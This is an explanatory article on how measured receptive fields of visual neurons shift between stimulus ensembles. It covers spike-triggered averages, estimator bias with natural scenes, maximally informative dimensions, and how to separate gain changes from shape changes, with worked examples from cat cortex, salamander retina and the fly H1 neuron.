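# Adaptation to stimulus statistics and shifts in measured receptive fields

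## What a measured receptive field is, and why it can depend on the stimuli

A sensory neuron's receptive field is a summary of which stimuli affect its firing. For a neuron in the visual system, it is the patch of the visual field that affects the cell's firing, together with the pattern of light and dark over the last fraction of a second that raises or lowers that firing. Experimenters infer it by showing a set of stimuli to an animal or a piece of isolated retina, recording the neuron's brief electrical pulses (spikes), and working out which weighting of the stimulus best predicts them. That weighting is the measured receptive field, or filter, and it often differs when the experimenter changes the stimuli.

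In *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*, Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006) recorded the responses of 40 cells in the cat's primary visual cortex to random noise and to video of a wooded landscape. In every cell, the filters measured with the two kinds of stimuli differed by more than measurement error. The differences were modest. Most of the change was in the cells' sensitivity to coarse detail, and their preferred orientation did not shift systematically.

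Sharpee and colleagues conclude that the cells adapted, meaning that exposure to one kind of stimulus changed how they responded. But a measured filter can also shift without any change in the cell, either because the estimate is biased or because the cell follows a fixed rule that the fitted model is too simple to capture.

### The measurement

*A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) sets out the basic procedure. The experimenter divides the recording into time bins of a few milliseconds and, for each bin, records the light intensities that came just before it in a single list. The list must go back as far as a stimulus can still affect the response. For a small display of 256 pixels with three colours, and a cell whose response depends on the last 15 frames, the list has 11,520 entries.

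The stimulus is usually white noise, a flickering checkerboard in which each square takes a new random intensity at each step, independent of all the others. Averaging the lists of intensities that preceded a spike gives the spike-triggered average (STA), which is the estimate of the filter. In one macaque retinal cell, the STA showed a bright spot with a weak dark ring around it, meaning that the cell fired after a brightening in one small region. The STA faded to nothing about 200 milliseconds before the spike, so light from earlier than that had no detectable effect.

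A filter alone does not predict firing, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and cannot fire without limit. The common remedy is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

r(t) = f(L*s)

Here s is the stimulus, L is the filter, and L*s is the sum of the stimulus values over space and recent time, each multiplied by its filter weight. The fixed curve f converts this sum into a firing rate r(t) and accounts for the threshold and any levelling-off at high rates. To estimate f, the experimenter groups moments with similar filter output and averages the spike count in each group.

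Suppose a cell weights two pixels by +2 and −1, and fires 10 spikes per second for each unit of positive filter output. Intensities of 0.5 and 0.2 above the mean give an output of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the cell fires 8 spikes per second. Intensities of 0.1 and 0.4 above the mean give −0.2, so the cell does not fire.

The model can do well on stimuli like those used to fit it. Chichilnisky fitted it to one macaque cell and then predicted the cell's responses to a new noise sequence with the same statistics. The typical error was 0.384 spikes per bin, compared with 0.382 for a prediction made by averaging the responses to nine earlier repeats of that new sequence. The model's predictions for a second cell were somewhat worse. Chichilnisky leaves open how well the model would handle very different stimuli. The procedure remains in use. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of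 primate retinal ganglion cells*, from 2026, starts with a black-and-white checkerboard and a spike-triggered average before it turns to natural movies.

### Gain and filter shape

Two filters can differ in size or shape. A difference in size is a difference in gain, the change in response per unit change in filtered stimulus, which is 10 spikes per second in the example above. If the gain falls to 5, the first stimulus produces 4 spikes per second instead of 8, and the second still produces none. The cell prefers the same stimuli but responds to them less. If instead the weights change from (+2, −1) to (+2, 0), the second stimulus produces 2 spikes per second instead of none. Such a change in shape can alter which stimuli the cell responds to.

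Weights of (+4, −2) with a gain of 5 predict the same responses as weights of (+2, −1) with a gain of 10, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether a loss of sensitivity belongs to the filter or to the curve. They settle it by convention. For example, *Synchronized amplification of local information transmission by peripheral retinal input* scales the filter so that its output varies exactly as much as the stimulus does. The filter then contains only the relative weights, and the overall sensitivity is part of the curve.

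Both kinds of change occur in the retina. *High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast* reports that gain drops by up to almost twofold at high contrast, depending on the cell type. In *Sensory adaptation*, Wark, Lundstrom and Fairhall (2007) give an example of a change of shape. In dim light, retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, sum light over a longer time and lose some of the inhibition from their surrounds.

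### Noise and natural scenes

The set of stimuli in an experiment is called the stimulus ensemble, and a few statistics describe it. The mean is the average intensity. Contrast is the size of the fluctuations relative to that mean. For noise, it is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Chichilnisky's colour noise had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.16 on each colour channel, so its contrast was 0.32.

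Correlations describe how well the intensity at one point predicts the intensity at another. The power spectrum expresses the same information about pairs of points as the amount of variation at each spatial frequency k. Low frequencies correspond to broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine texture. White noise has equal power at all frequencies within its range. In natural scenes, power falls off roughly as 1/k², and most of the variation is coarse. Neighbouring points in a forest, for example, tend to have similar brightness.

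The spectrum still leaves out much of an image's structure. Gaussian noise (noise with bell-curve statistics, fully described by its mean and pairwise correlations) can have exactly the same spectrum as a natural scene but far fewer oriented edges. An edge requires many frequencies to align at one place, a higher-order property that pairwise correlations don't capture.

Sharpee and colleagues matched their noise to their film in mean luminance and contrast, which rules out the simplest explanations for the shift in filters. But the two ensembles could still drive a given cell differently. For static patterns, the film had more power at low spatial frequencies, so it drove a cell tuned to coarse detail more strongly than the noise did, even though overall contrast was equal.

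### Four ways to get a different filter

Suppose, then, that an experimenter has a filter from noise and a filter from film, and they disagree.

Filters measured with noise and with natural scenes may differ because the estimate is biased. For a cell that follows the LN model, the spike-triggered average recovers the filter under Gaussian noise but may not recover it under natural scenes, however long the recording. If bias accounts for the whole disagreement, the cell has one filter, a better estimator will find it from either ensemble, and the LN model built on it should predict responses to new stimuli of both kinds. Bias accounted for some of the disagreement in the cat recordings. When Sharpee and colleagues replaced the standard linear estimate for the film with one designed to avoid the bias, the film filter came closer to the noise filter in all 40 cells, but a difference remained.

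The cell may be unchanged but more complicated than the model fitted to it. Sharpee and colleagues compare this to fitting a straight line to a curve, where the best line depends on which part of the curve the data cover. This mismatch can also change a filter's shape. Suppose a cell has two inputs, x and y, that fluctuate independently, and its firing rate is x + xy. If both inputs average 1, the best linear weights on x and y are 2 and 1. If the average of y rises to 3, the weights become 4 and 1, so the weight on x relative to y doubles even though the cell still follows the same rule.

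In *Intrinsic Gain Modulation and Adaptive Neural Coding*, Hong, Lundstrom and Fairhall (2008) simulated neurons realistically, using equations for the ion currents that produce a spike. They held every parameter constant, and the fitted LN model still changed with the mean and variance of the input. In such cases, a filter fitted to one stimulus ensemble will fail on another, although a single richer model could describe the responses to both. This is a serious possibility in the cortex because, in the cells that Sharpee and colleagues could check, the best single filter captured only about 35% of the information that a spike carried about the stimulus.

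Fast gain control is a common special case of a fixed nonlinear rule. In the usual description, a circuit divides each cell's drive by a measure of the current activity of many cells. The equation stays the same, but the divisor grows when the scene has high contrast, so the fitted gain drops. Wark and colleagues report a gain change within about 100 milliseconds in H1, a motion-sensitive neuron of the fly. To predict the response to a new stimulus, a researcher has to know what else is in the scene, including parts that would not make the cell fire on their own. Once the model includes the divisor, the same parameters should work for every stimulus ensemble.

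Slow adaptation is different in kind, because the cell or its circuit enters a new internal state that outlasts the stimulus. The same image, shown again after a minute of other stimuli, produces a different response. A model based only on the last few hundred milliseconds of the stimulus cannot predict this change; predicting it requires the longer history of stimulation and a rule for how the state builds up and decays. That rule may have no single time constant. Wark and colleagues note that when experimenters lengthened the cycle between low and high variance from 5 to 40 seconds, the slow drift in H1's firing rate lengthened in proportion.

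Researchers often use the word "adaptation" for all of these except bias. *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision* (2020) applies it to changes that take anywhere from 100 milliseconds to days. Hong and colleagues use "intrinsic adaptation" for changes in the fit of a fixed system, and Wark and colleagues consider it a somewhat philosophical question whether such effects should be called adaptation. The distinction does have practical consequences for prediction. In a stricter usage, "adaptation" means a change of internal state, caused by recent stimulation, that alters the response to the same later stimulus. The term "apparent adaptation" then covers cases where the fit changes but the system's parameters do not. This distinction is slightly unclear for fast gain control, because a divisor that persists for a tenth of a second is also a kind of internal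 state.

Showing that a shift is useful also does little to establish that the cell has adapted. The efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory cells use their limited response range to carry as much information as possible about their usual inputs. When the inputs spread over a wider range, an efficient cell should respond less steeply to cover them. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) cites H1 as a neuron that does this. But a fixed nonlinearity can also produce a gain that falls as the input variance rises, so a shift in the efficient direction could be either real or apparent adaptation.

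### Early work on contrast

The confusion over names began in the field's first decade. In the early 1970s Frank Werblin, working on the retina of the mudpuppy (a large salamander), proposed two separate gain controls, one governed by the level of light and the other by change in it. Shapley and Victor (1978), in *The effect of contrast on the transfer properties of cat retinal ganglion cells*, adopted the idea and named the second mechanism "contrast gain control".

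They showed cats striped patterns whose contrast rose and fell at six or eight temporal frequencies at once, then repeated the test at up to eight times the contrast. In a linear system, an eightfold increase in contrast would have made every response eight times larger. In one cell, the response grew about threefold at 0.5 Hz and more than twentyfold at 15 Hz. The responses to fast flicker also came earlier in the cycle at higher contrast. So contrast changed the temporal shape of the filter as well as its gain.

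Shapley and Victor then ruled out simpler explanations. If the responses were just saturating, the tuning should have depended on the size of the response. But when they moved a high-contrast pattern to a position where it barely drove the cell, the response shrank about tenfold while its frequency tuning kept the high-contrast shape. A low-contrast pattern in the best position gave responses of similar size with quite different tuning. Adaptation to the light level could not explain the results either, because flicker at 4 to 15 Hz had the strongest influence, and a mechanism that tracks average brightness would hardly respond to it. They also showed that a filter followed by a fixed nonlinear function and a second filter could only rescale the tuning. Their own model adds a second pathway that measures contrast at many points around the cell and uses the result to adjust the main filter.

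In the visual cortex, reports of contrast adaptation begin with Maffei, Fiorentini and Bisti in 1973 and continue through the 1980s. Ohzawa, Sclar and Freeman (1985), in *Contrast gain control in the cat's visual system*, found a mean time constant of about 6 seconds, with wide variation between cells. They also found that only stimulation of the central part of the receptive field produced the adaptation, whereas Shapley and Victor's retinal model pools contrast over a region at least as large as the whole receptive field. The two papers appear to use "contrast gain control" for different processes.

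### The order of the checks

A researcher with two conflicting filters does best to check the estimates first, because bias in the filters would carry over into every later comparison. If the filters still differ with a better estimator, the next step is to determine how much of the difference is in gain and how much is in shape. The researcher can then simulate a cell with fixed rules, present both stimulus ensembles to it, and run the same analysis to see how much of the shift still appears.

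If the fixed cell does not reproduce a shift, it is worth going back to the recordings to look for a gradual change in the response after each switch of ensemble, and for something in the cell or circuit that changes with it. Fitting a model with a divisor to all the ensembles together tests whether fast gain control is enough to explain the shift. All of these checks are hardest when comparing noise with natural scenes, because the two ensembles differ in many statistics at once. The same checks apply to language models, where a neuron or other internal feature can seem to change its role with the surrounding text even though the model's weights stay fixed while it runs.

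## Estimating the filter under each stimulus set without bias

The usual way to measure a filter with correlated stimuli is to compute the spike-triggered average and correct it for the correlations. *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses* (2013) traces this approach to de Boer and coworkers, who wanted to separate the inner ear's filtering of sound from the nonlinear step in which auditory neurons produce spikes. The corrected average is the standard linear estimate that gave biased film filters in the cat recordings.

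### Correcting the average for correlations

Let s now be the stimulus with each intensity measured from its mean, and let r be the number of spikes in a time bin. Averaging the product s r over the whole recording gives E[s r], which is proportional to the spike-triggered average (STA).

The spike-triggered average needs no correction when the stimulus is white Gaussian noise. Chichilnisky proves this by pairing each stimulus with its mirror image across the filter's direction. The two stimuli are equally common and give the same filter output, so the cell responds equally to both. When they are added, only the component along the filter remains. Every stimulus has such a partner, so the spike-triggered average points along the filter.

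Correlated stimuli break this symmetry. If two neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together and only one of them drives the cell, the other will also tend to be bright before a spike, and the STA will show too large a region. The standard correction is

w = C⁻¹E[s r]

where C is the covariance matrix, a table of the average product of every pair of stimulus values, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. This is the formula for ordinary linear regression. It gives the weights that best predict r as a weighted sum of the intensities.

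Regression finds the filter of a neuron with a threshold when the stimuli are Gaussian, even though such a neuron does not compute a weighted sum. This follows from a theorem in communications engineering. In *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals*, Bussgang (1952) proved that if x and y are Gaussian signals and a fixed curve V distorts y, the correlation of x with V(y) is proportional to the correlation of x with y, however severe the distortion.

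The proof is short. Scale both signals to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and call their correlation ρ. For Gaussian signals, the average of x at any given value of y is ρy, which is a straight line. It follows that

E[x V(y)] = ρ E[y V(y)]

and the last factor depends only on the distortion. For a rectifier, which passes positive values unchanged and blocks negative ones, it is 0.5.

In an LN cell, y is the filter output, V is the curve f, and x is any one pixel. The theorem then gives E[s r] = K C L, where L is the true filter and K is a single number. Multiplying by C⁻¹ leaves K L, so the threshold affects the length of the estimate but not its direction. The method fails when K is zero. This happens in a cell that responds equally to a pattern and its negative, because the stimuli before its spikes average to zero.

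### A fixed cell with two different filters

A hypothetical cell fires one spike (r = 1) when pixel 1 equals 2 and is otherwise silent. Pixel 2 has no effect on it.

In ensemble A, pixel 1 takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and pixel 2 is +1 or −1 at random. The variances are 2.5 and 1, and the covariance is zero. The cell fires exactly when pixel 1 is 2, which is a quarter of the time, so E[s r] = (0.5, 0). Dividing by the variances gives w = (0.2, 0), which correctly assigns no weight to pixel 2.

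In ensemble B, pixel 1 behaves as before, but pixel 2 is always the sign of pixel 1. The covariance is now 1.5, and E[s r] = (0.5, 0.25). The inverse of C has rows (4, −6) and (−6, 10), so

w = (4 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.25, −6 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.25) = (0.5, −0.5)

An inhibitory region has appeared at pixel 2, as strong as the excitation at pixel 1, although the cell has not changed. These are exact averages, so a longer recording would give the same result.

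The negative weight arises because it helps a linear formula follow a response that is not linear. The cell's response stays at zero as pixel 1 goes from −1 to 1. A sloping line in pixel 1 alone cannot be flat there, but subtracting pixel 2 flattens it:

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Spikes | Best linear prediction from pixel 1 | Best linear prediction from both pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
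| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Using both pixels lowers the total squared error from 0.35 to 0.25.

Bussgang's proof assumes that the average of pixel 2 rises linearly with pixel 1. In ensemble B, this average jumps from −1 to 1 and is flat on either side of the jump. If pixel 2 followed pixel 1 as it would in Gaussian noise with the same covariances, its average at spike times would be 1.2 instead of 1. E[s r] would then be (0.5, 0.3), and the formula would return (0.2, 0), as in ensemble A.

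### The size of the bias with natural scenes

Natural images contain many nonlinear relationships between pixels. In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004) used a simulation to measure how these relationships affect the STA. Their model neuron had one filter and a noisy threshold. It was based on the simple cells of the visual cortex, which respond to light and dark bars at a particular position and orientation. The stimuli were 30-by-30-pixel patches of photographs. They calculated the STA from the model's exact firing probabilities, so random spiking contributed no error. Even so, the corrected STA had an overlap of only about 0.14 with the true filter, on a scale where 1 means the same shape and 0 means no resemblance.

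They also compared photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance matrix. For the same model cell, the correction recovered the filter from the noise but a distorted version from the photographs. The correlations between pairs of pixels were identical, so the distortion must have come from the higher-order structure of the photographs.

Sharpee, Rust and Bialek show mathematically that the bias arises only when the stimuli are non-Gaussian and the response is nonlinear. A perfectly linear cell gives the right filter with any stimuli. A cell with so much internal noise that its threshold becomes nearly linear does too, but this helps little in practice because the correction then strongly amplifies the noise in the measured STA.

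Intensities in natural scenes are distributed asymmetrically around their mean, which also biases the estimated filter. Correcting for correlations does not remove this bias. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) developed a separate correction for it in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*.

### Searching for the most informative filter

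Another option is to give up on averages and search for the filter whose output is most informative about the spikes, known as the maximally informative dimension (MID). If a filter matters to the cell, some values of its output will be more common before a spike than in the ensemble as a whole. The STA registers only a difference in the mean. The MID search uses any difference between the two distributions. For a candidate filter v with output x, it maximizes

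I(v) = Σ P(x | spike) log₂ [P(x | spike) / P(x)]

where the sum runs over bins of x and the result is in bits per spike.

In ensemble A, for example, the filter (1, 0) outputs 2 before every spike but only a quarter of the time overall, so it carries log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits of information. The filter (0, 1) outputs +1 and −1 equally often whether or not the cell fires, so it carries no information.

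For their cat recordings, Sharpee and colleagues started the search from the STA. They computed the filter's output for every stimulus and sorted the outputs into 21 bins, once for all stimuli and once for those that preceded a spike. A stimulus that preceded two spikes counted twice. From these two histograms they calculated I(v), and then the change in the filter's weights that would increase it fastest. They looked for a better filter in that direction and repeated the process up to 3,000 times.

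Such a search can get stuck on a minor peak, so they sometimes accepted a less informative filter. They allowed this less often as the search went on, but periodically allowed it more freely again. They also held out an eighth of the data and calculated the filter's information on it every 100 steps. They stopped the search if this information had dropped by a quarter of its maximum, which would suggest that the filter had begun to fit noise. Once the search ends, the ratio of the two histograms gives the shape of the curve f.

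The method works because an LN cell's spikes depend on the stimulus only through the output of its true filter. That output carries all the information a spike conveys about the stimulus, so no other filter's output can carry more. This holds for any stimulus ensemble and any curve. *The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction* (2015) connects the search to maximum likelihood, a more familiar method that chooses the model under which the recorded spikes are most probable. Multiplying all of a filter's weights by the same number leaves I(v) unchanged, so the search finds the filter's shape but not its gain.

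More than one filter can carry the maximum information. In ensemble B, the filters (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) both single out the one stimulus that makes the cell fire, so both carry 2 bits, as does almost every other filter. The ensemble never shows the two pixels with opposite signs, and no analysis can make up for those missing stimuli. Even ensemble A does not identify a unique filter if the curve may take any shape. The filter (0.5, −0.5) fits its eight stimuli perfectly with a curve that predicts firing at an output of 0.5, silence at 1 and firing again at 1.5. In a real experiment each bin holds many different stimuli, so jagged curves like this one are much less likely to fit. The experimenter still has to check that each ensemble varies enough along the patterns that distinguish the two filters.

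### Tests on simulated and recorded cells

The MID reached an overlap of 0.92 with about 50,000 spikes on the model simple cell for which the corrected STA had an overlap of 0.14. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek also tested the problem of conflicting filters more directly by playing a recording of English prose and one of Russian prose to a model auditory neuron with a fixed filter. The STAs from the two languages differed from each other and from the true filter, while the two MIDs matched each other and the true filter almost perfectly.

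The method's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. For a filter with D weights and N spikes, the overlap should fall short of 1 by roughly D/(2N). With 900 weights and 50,000 spikes, the formula gives 0.009, but the actual shortfall was 0.08, so the formula is a better guide to how the error scales than to its size. A filter with twice as many weights needs about twice as many spikes for the same accuracy. In the cat study, Sharpee and colleagues reduced the images to 16 × 16 pixels and used three time frames, giving 768 weights. They tried to have more spikes than weights, whereas the simulation had more than 50 spikes per weight.

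The true filter of a recorded cell is unknown, but the MID can be partially checked against the STA using noise, where the STA should also be unbiased. In 31 of the 40 cat cells, the STA and the MID from noise did not differ significantly. Sharpee and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to slight correlations in their noise. The agreement is reassuring about the search itself, but it cannot show how well the MID does with natural scenes, where its accuracy matters most.

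The argument for the MID also assumes that the cell has only one filter. Complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a bar at any of several nearby positions, need at least two. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek simulated a complex cell that fired when either of two filters had a large enough output, positive or negative. The best single filter captured about 60% of the information per spike. With natural images, a randomly chosen filter had a good chance of doing as well, so capturing that much information is not evidence that a filter is right.

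In cells like this, a single MID can include a pattern that has no influence on the cell, and this pattern can change with the ensemble. The MIDs from noise and from film may therefore differ even if the cell does not change. To test whether one filter is enough, researchers can show the same stretch of stimulus many times. The variation of the firing rate over that stretch gives the total information per spike without any model of the cell. If I(v) is well below this total, they can search for two or more filters together. In the simulated complex cell, a pair of filters found together captured about 90% of the information, the same as the true pair within error.

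Rowekamp and Sharpee (2011) show in *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* that finding the filters one at a time, though easier, introduces a bias of its own when the stimuli are natural. In their simulations, searching for all of them at once was feasible for up to three filters.

### Controls for comparing two filters

Even with an unbiased estimator, two filters can differ because of how the researcher smoothed them or because one recording was noisier.

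Smoothing is a particular problem with natural scenes. They contain little fine detail, so the inverse covariance matrix greatly amplifies noise at high spatial frequencies. Researchers therefore use regularization, a constraint that keeps the weights small or smooth. One common form adds a constant to every variance before inverting the matrix.

Suppose a linear cell has a weight of 1 on both coarse and fine detail, and the regularization constant is 0.1. White noise with a variance of 1 at both scales gives an estimate of 1/1.1 = 0.91 for each weight. Natural scenes with variances of 10 and 0.1 give 10/10.1 = 0.99 for coarse detail and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for fine detail. The cell's sensitivity to fine detail appears to fall from 0.91 to 0.5, even though the constant was the same in both analyses. Regularization therefore has to affect both filters equally for the comparison to be fair. A simple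 way to achieve this is to compare the filters only at spatial frequencies where regularization barely alters either one, so that it does not cause any difference that remains.

Stopping the search for a filter early is a less visible form of regularization. In the cat study, the early-stopping rule often took effect with noise but seldom with natural scenes. Sharpee and colleagues explain that the search with noise started from an STA that was already close to the best filter. This is plausible, but the two filters were still not estimated in exactly the same way.

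Spike counts need matching too, because one ensemble usually makes the cell fire more than the other. Spikes can be discarded at random from the recording with more spikes until the counts are equal, and this can be repeated several times. Without matching, the filter estimated from fewer spikes is noisier. Chance differences between the two histograms also register as information, which inflates I(v) by roughly the number of bins divided by the number of spikes in data used to fit the filter. Matching the counts rules out differences caused only by the amount of data, but not errors that persist with unlimited data.

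Split-half reliability shows how large a difference to expect from noise. The researcher divides each recording in two, estimates a filter from each half, and correlates the two filters. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 for one ensemble and 0.45 for the other. If the cell had the same filter throughout, filters estimated from half-recordings of different ensembles should correlate at about √(0.8 × 0.45) = 0.6. A measured value of 0.6 is then no evidence of a difference, while a value of 0.3 would be hard to attribute to noise. It is best to build each half from alternating blocks, so that a slow drift in recording quality affects both halves alike. Split-half reliability cannot detect bias, because both halves can share it. In the two-pixel example, both halves of ensemble B would give (0.5, −0.5) and correlate perfectly.

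Simulating a cell with a fixed filter can reveal errors that persist in both halves. The researcher builds an LN cell with a realistic filter and curve, presents both ensembles to it, and adjusts it to produce as many spikes as the real cell. The researcher then runs the simulated responses through the whole analysis, including the regularization and stopping rule. If the two resulting filters differ as much as the real ones did, the analysis alone can account for the shift. If they differ much less, the estimator, smoothing and spike counts together do not explain the shift, at least for cells like the simulated one. However, the simulation assumes one filter and one curve, so it cannot rule out that a fixed cell with more complicated rules produced the shift.

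Sharpee and colleagues used simulated cells of this kind to check their information measurements, with between 80 and 13,000 spikes in the test data. Measured information fell substantially when spikes were few, but it fell equally for noise and for natural scenes. This supports their comparison of how much information the filters carry. To support a claim about the filters' shape, the researcher also needs to estimate a simulated cell's filter from each ensemble and compare the two shapes.

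### Predicting responses within and across ensembles

To test the filter and the curve together, the researcher fits an LN model to part of the data from one ensemble and predicts the responses in the rest. A model that has fitted noise will predict poorly, so this test rules out overfitting, but it can miss bias entirely. In ensemble B, for example, the filter (0.5, −0.5) gives outputs of −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the cell fires only when the output is 0.5. An LN model with this filter and a threshold of 0.25 predicts every response correctly, even though the filter's inhibitory region is false.

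The error appears when the same model is used to predict responses to ensemble A. When pixel 1 is 1 and pixel 2 is −1, the filter output is 1, so the model predicts a spike, but the cell is silent. The model predicts the responses to the other seven stimuli correctly. The filter from ensemble A, (0.2, 0), with a threshold of 0.3, however, correctly predicts every response in both ensembles.

If the LN model fitted to one ensemble predicts the responses to both as well as each ensemble's own model does, that model is enough, and there is no need to suppose that the cell changed. The other filter probably reflects bias or a lack of variety in its stimuli. If each model instead does clearly worse on the other ensemble, as happened with the filters from the cat recordings, neither model describes the cell under both. Adaptation would produce this result, but so could a cell that doesn't change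 and has several filters or a divisive term.

The comparison must account for how predictable the responses are. A cell may fire less reliably to noise than to film, so even a perfect model would predict its responses to noise less well. Repeating a stimulus shows how much of the response is reproducible, and researchers can express the accuracy of each prediction as a fraction of that. They should also make each prediction with both the original curve and one refitted to the new ensemble. If the predictions fail with the original curve but recover with the refitted one, the filter's shape still holds and the change is in the gain or another part of the curve.

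## Separating a change of gain from a change of filter shape

Once the estimates are sound, the researcher has to work out how much of the remaining difference between two filters is a change in gain. The researcher cannot determine this from the size of the filters because, as explained earlier, the same sensitivity can be assigned to either the filter or the output curve.

### Where to count the gain

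Multiplying every weight in the filter by a positive number a leaves the predicted firing rates unchanged if the researcher also stretches the output curve horizontally by the same factor:

f(L*s) = g(aL*s), where g(x) = f(x/a)

The value of a has to be set by convention. A common choice is to give every filter unit length by dividing its weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. Any change in overall sensitivity then appears in the slope of the curve.

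The alternative is to put the gain in the filter. The researcher stretches one ensemble's curve horizontally until it matches the other's, then multiplies the first ensemble's filter by the same factor. Kim and Rieke, in *Temporal Contrast Adaptation in the Input and Output Signals*, did this for salamander retinal ganglion cells. They recorded the current reaching each cell while a light flickered at low or high contrast. For one cell, they stretched the low-contrast curve by a factor of 1.3 and multiplied the low-contrast filter by 1.3. The method worked in 28 of 32 cells. Kim and Rieke left out the other four because their curves changed shape, so stretching could not make them match.

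Matching the curves is necessary because a filter fitted by regression can shrink even if the cell does not change. Suppose a fixed cell fires 10 spikes per second for each unit of positive filter output, up to a maximum of 20. With Gaussian stimuli, the factor K by which regression scales the true filter is the average slope of the curve over the outputs that occur. If the output has a standard deviation of 1, it falls on the sloping part of the curve, between 0 and 2, about 48% of the time, so the average slope is 4.8. Doubling the contrast lowers the percentage to 34% and the average slope to 3.4, so the fitted filter shrinks by 29%.

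The fitted curve also changes with contrast. It reaches its ceiling at a filter output of 9.5 at the lower contrast and 6.8 at the higher one. Stretching the high-contrast curve by 1.4 along that axis makes the two curves match, and multiplying the high-contrast filter by 1.4 removes the apparent loss of gain.

If the filter's shape changes, no convention gives a single correct figure for the gain. Suppose a cell's filter has one weight for the latest stimulus frame and one for the frame before. The weights are (4, 2) at low contrast and (3, 1) at high contrast, and the output curves already match.

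| | Low contrast | High contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 4 | 3 | −25% |
| Length of filter | 4.47 | 3.16 | −29% |
| Output for two bright frames (1, 1) | 6 | 4 | −33% |
| Output for dark, then bright (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | None |
| Unit-length filter | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.95, 0.32) | Less weight on the earlier frame |

The cell has become less sensitive to slow changes in light but is just as sensitive to fast ones, so its gain has to be given separately for each temporal frequency. Kim and Rieke also found that, at high contrast, the filters of all 28 cells lost sensitivity to slow flicker but were almost unchanged above 10 Hz. This loss made the filters peak earlier.

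If a cell has more than one filter, a change in the gain of one can change the shape of the measured filter. In the example, (4, 2) is 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), and (3, 1) is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). A cell that combines a slow filter, (1, 1), with a fast one, (1, −1), could produce this shift by turning down the slow filter, without changing the shape of either. Liu and Gollisch (2015) found in *Spike-Triggered Covariance Analysis Reveals Phenomenological Diversity of Contrast Adaptation in the Retina* that this kind of description works for most of the contrast-induced changes in salamander ganglion cells. They used spike-triggered covariance, which finds several filters at once by comparing how widely stimuli vary before spikes with how widely they vary overall. Filters that stayed the same at every contrast, with weights that depended on contrast, accounted for most of the change in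 timing.

### Rescaling in a fly motion neuron

Brenner, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2000), in *Adaptive Rescaling Maximizes Information Transmission*, studied a change that was almost entirely in gain. They recorded from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly that fires when the scene moves horizontally in one direction and stops firing when it moves in the other. The fly watched light and dark vertical bars move together at a randomly varying velocity. The researchers changed the range of velocities and kept everything else the same, including the pattern's contrast.

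In the first experiment, the velocity changed slowly, over about a second, and had a standard deviation of 2.3 degrees per second. Brenner and colleagues showed the same 20-second sequence 180 times and averaged the responses. They then doubled every velocity in the sequence, which raised the standard deviation to 4.6. Because the velocity changed so slowly, they could plot the firing rate against the velocity 30 milliseconds earlier without estimating a filter, so the gain was in spikes per second for each degree per second of motion.

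Doubling the velocities barely changed how H1's firing rate rose and fell, and raised its average only from 69 to 75 spikes per second. With a fixed gain and no ceiling, H1 would have roughly doubled its firing. The two response curves had similar shapes but different widths, and they overlapped when Brenner and colleagues divided velocity by its standard deviation and firing rate by its mean. Motion at 4.6 degrees per second in the wider ensemble had about the same effect as motion at 2.3 degrees per second in the narrower one.

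Besides the match in average rate, the variability from one repeat to the next and the distribution of intervals between spikes overlapped after division by the mean rate.

The second experiment used velocities that changed within about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cell to follow each change. The standard deviation of the velocity took four values from 18 to 180 degrees per second. Unlike the first experiment, this one required filters, and the researchers found two using spike-triggered covariance. The main filter smoothed the velocity over about 50 milliseconds. The other was approximately the derivative of the main filter, so it measured smoothed acceleration. The researchers scaled the main filter so that a constant velocity passed through it unchanged, which kept its output in degrees per second.

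In those units, the response curves from different ensembles looked very different, but they overlapped once the researchers divided each filter's output by its standard deviation and the firing rate by its mean. This result does not depend on how they scaled the filters, since doubling a filter doubles both its output and the output's standard deviation. The filters also differed slightly in shape between ensembles, which the overlap of the curves does not measure.

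The rescaling had a limit. With very large variances, the pattern moved too fast for the cell to follow, and its response dropped sharply.

### The stretch-factor test

Brenner and colleagues then asked whether H1's gain was the best one for the velocities it received. They took the measured response curve r(s) from the slow experiment and replaced it with r(λs), where λ is a stretch factor. A λ of 2 makes the curve twice as steep, and a λ of 0.5 makes it half as steep. For each value, they calculated how much information the firing rate would carry about the velocity:

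I = S[P(r)] − Σ P(r) S[P(n|r)]

Here S is entropy, which measures in bits how varied a set of values is. The first term is the entropy of the firing rates that the stimuli produce. The second is the average entropy due to noise n when the stimulus is the same.

A toy cell shows why the result should have a peak. Suppose velocities s are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and a noiseless cell has four firing levels, 0 to 3. It rounds λs down to a whole number and never goes above level 3. With λ = 1, each level occurs a quarter of the time, so the cell conveys 2 bits. With λ = 2, the curve is too steep. The cell uses its lower three levels for velocities below 1.5 and stays at the top level the other five-eighths of the time, so it conveys only 1.55 bits. With λ = 0.5, the curve is so shallow that the cell never goes above level 1, and it conveys 1 bit.

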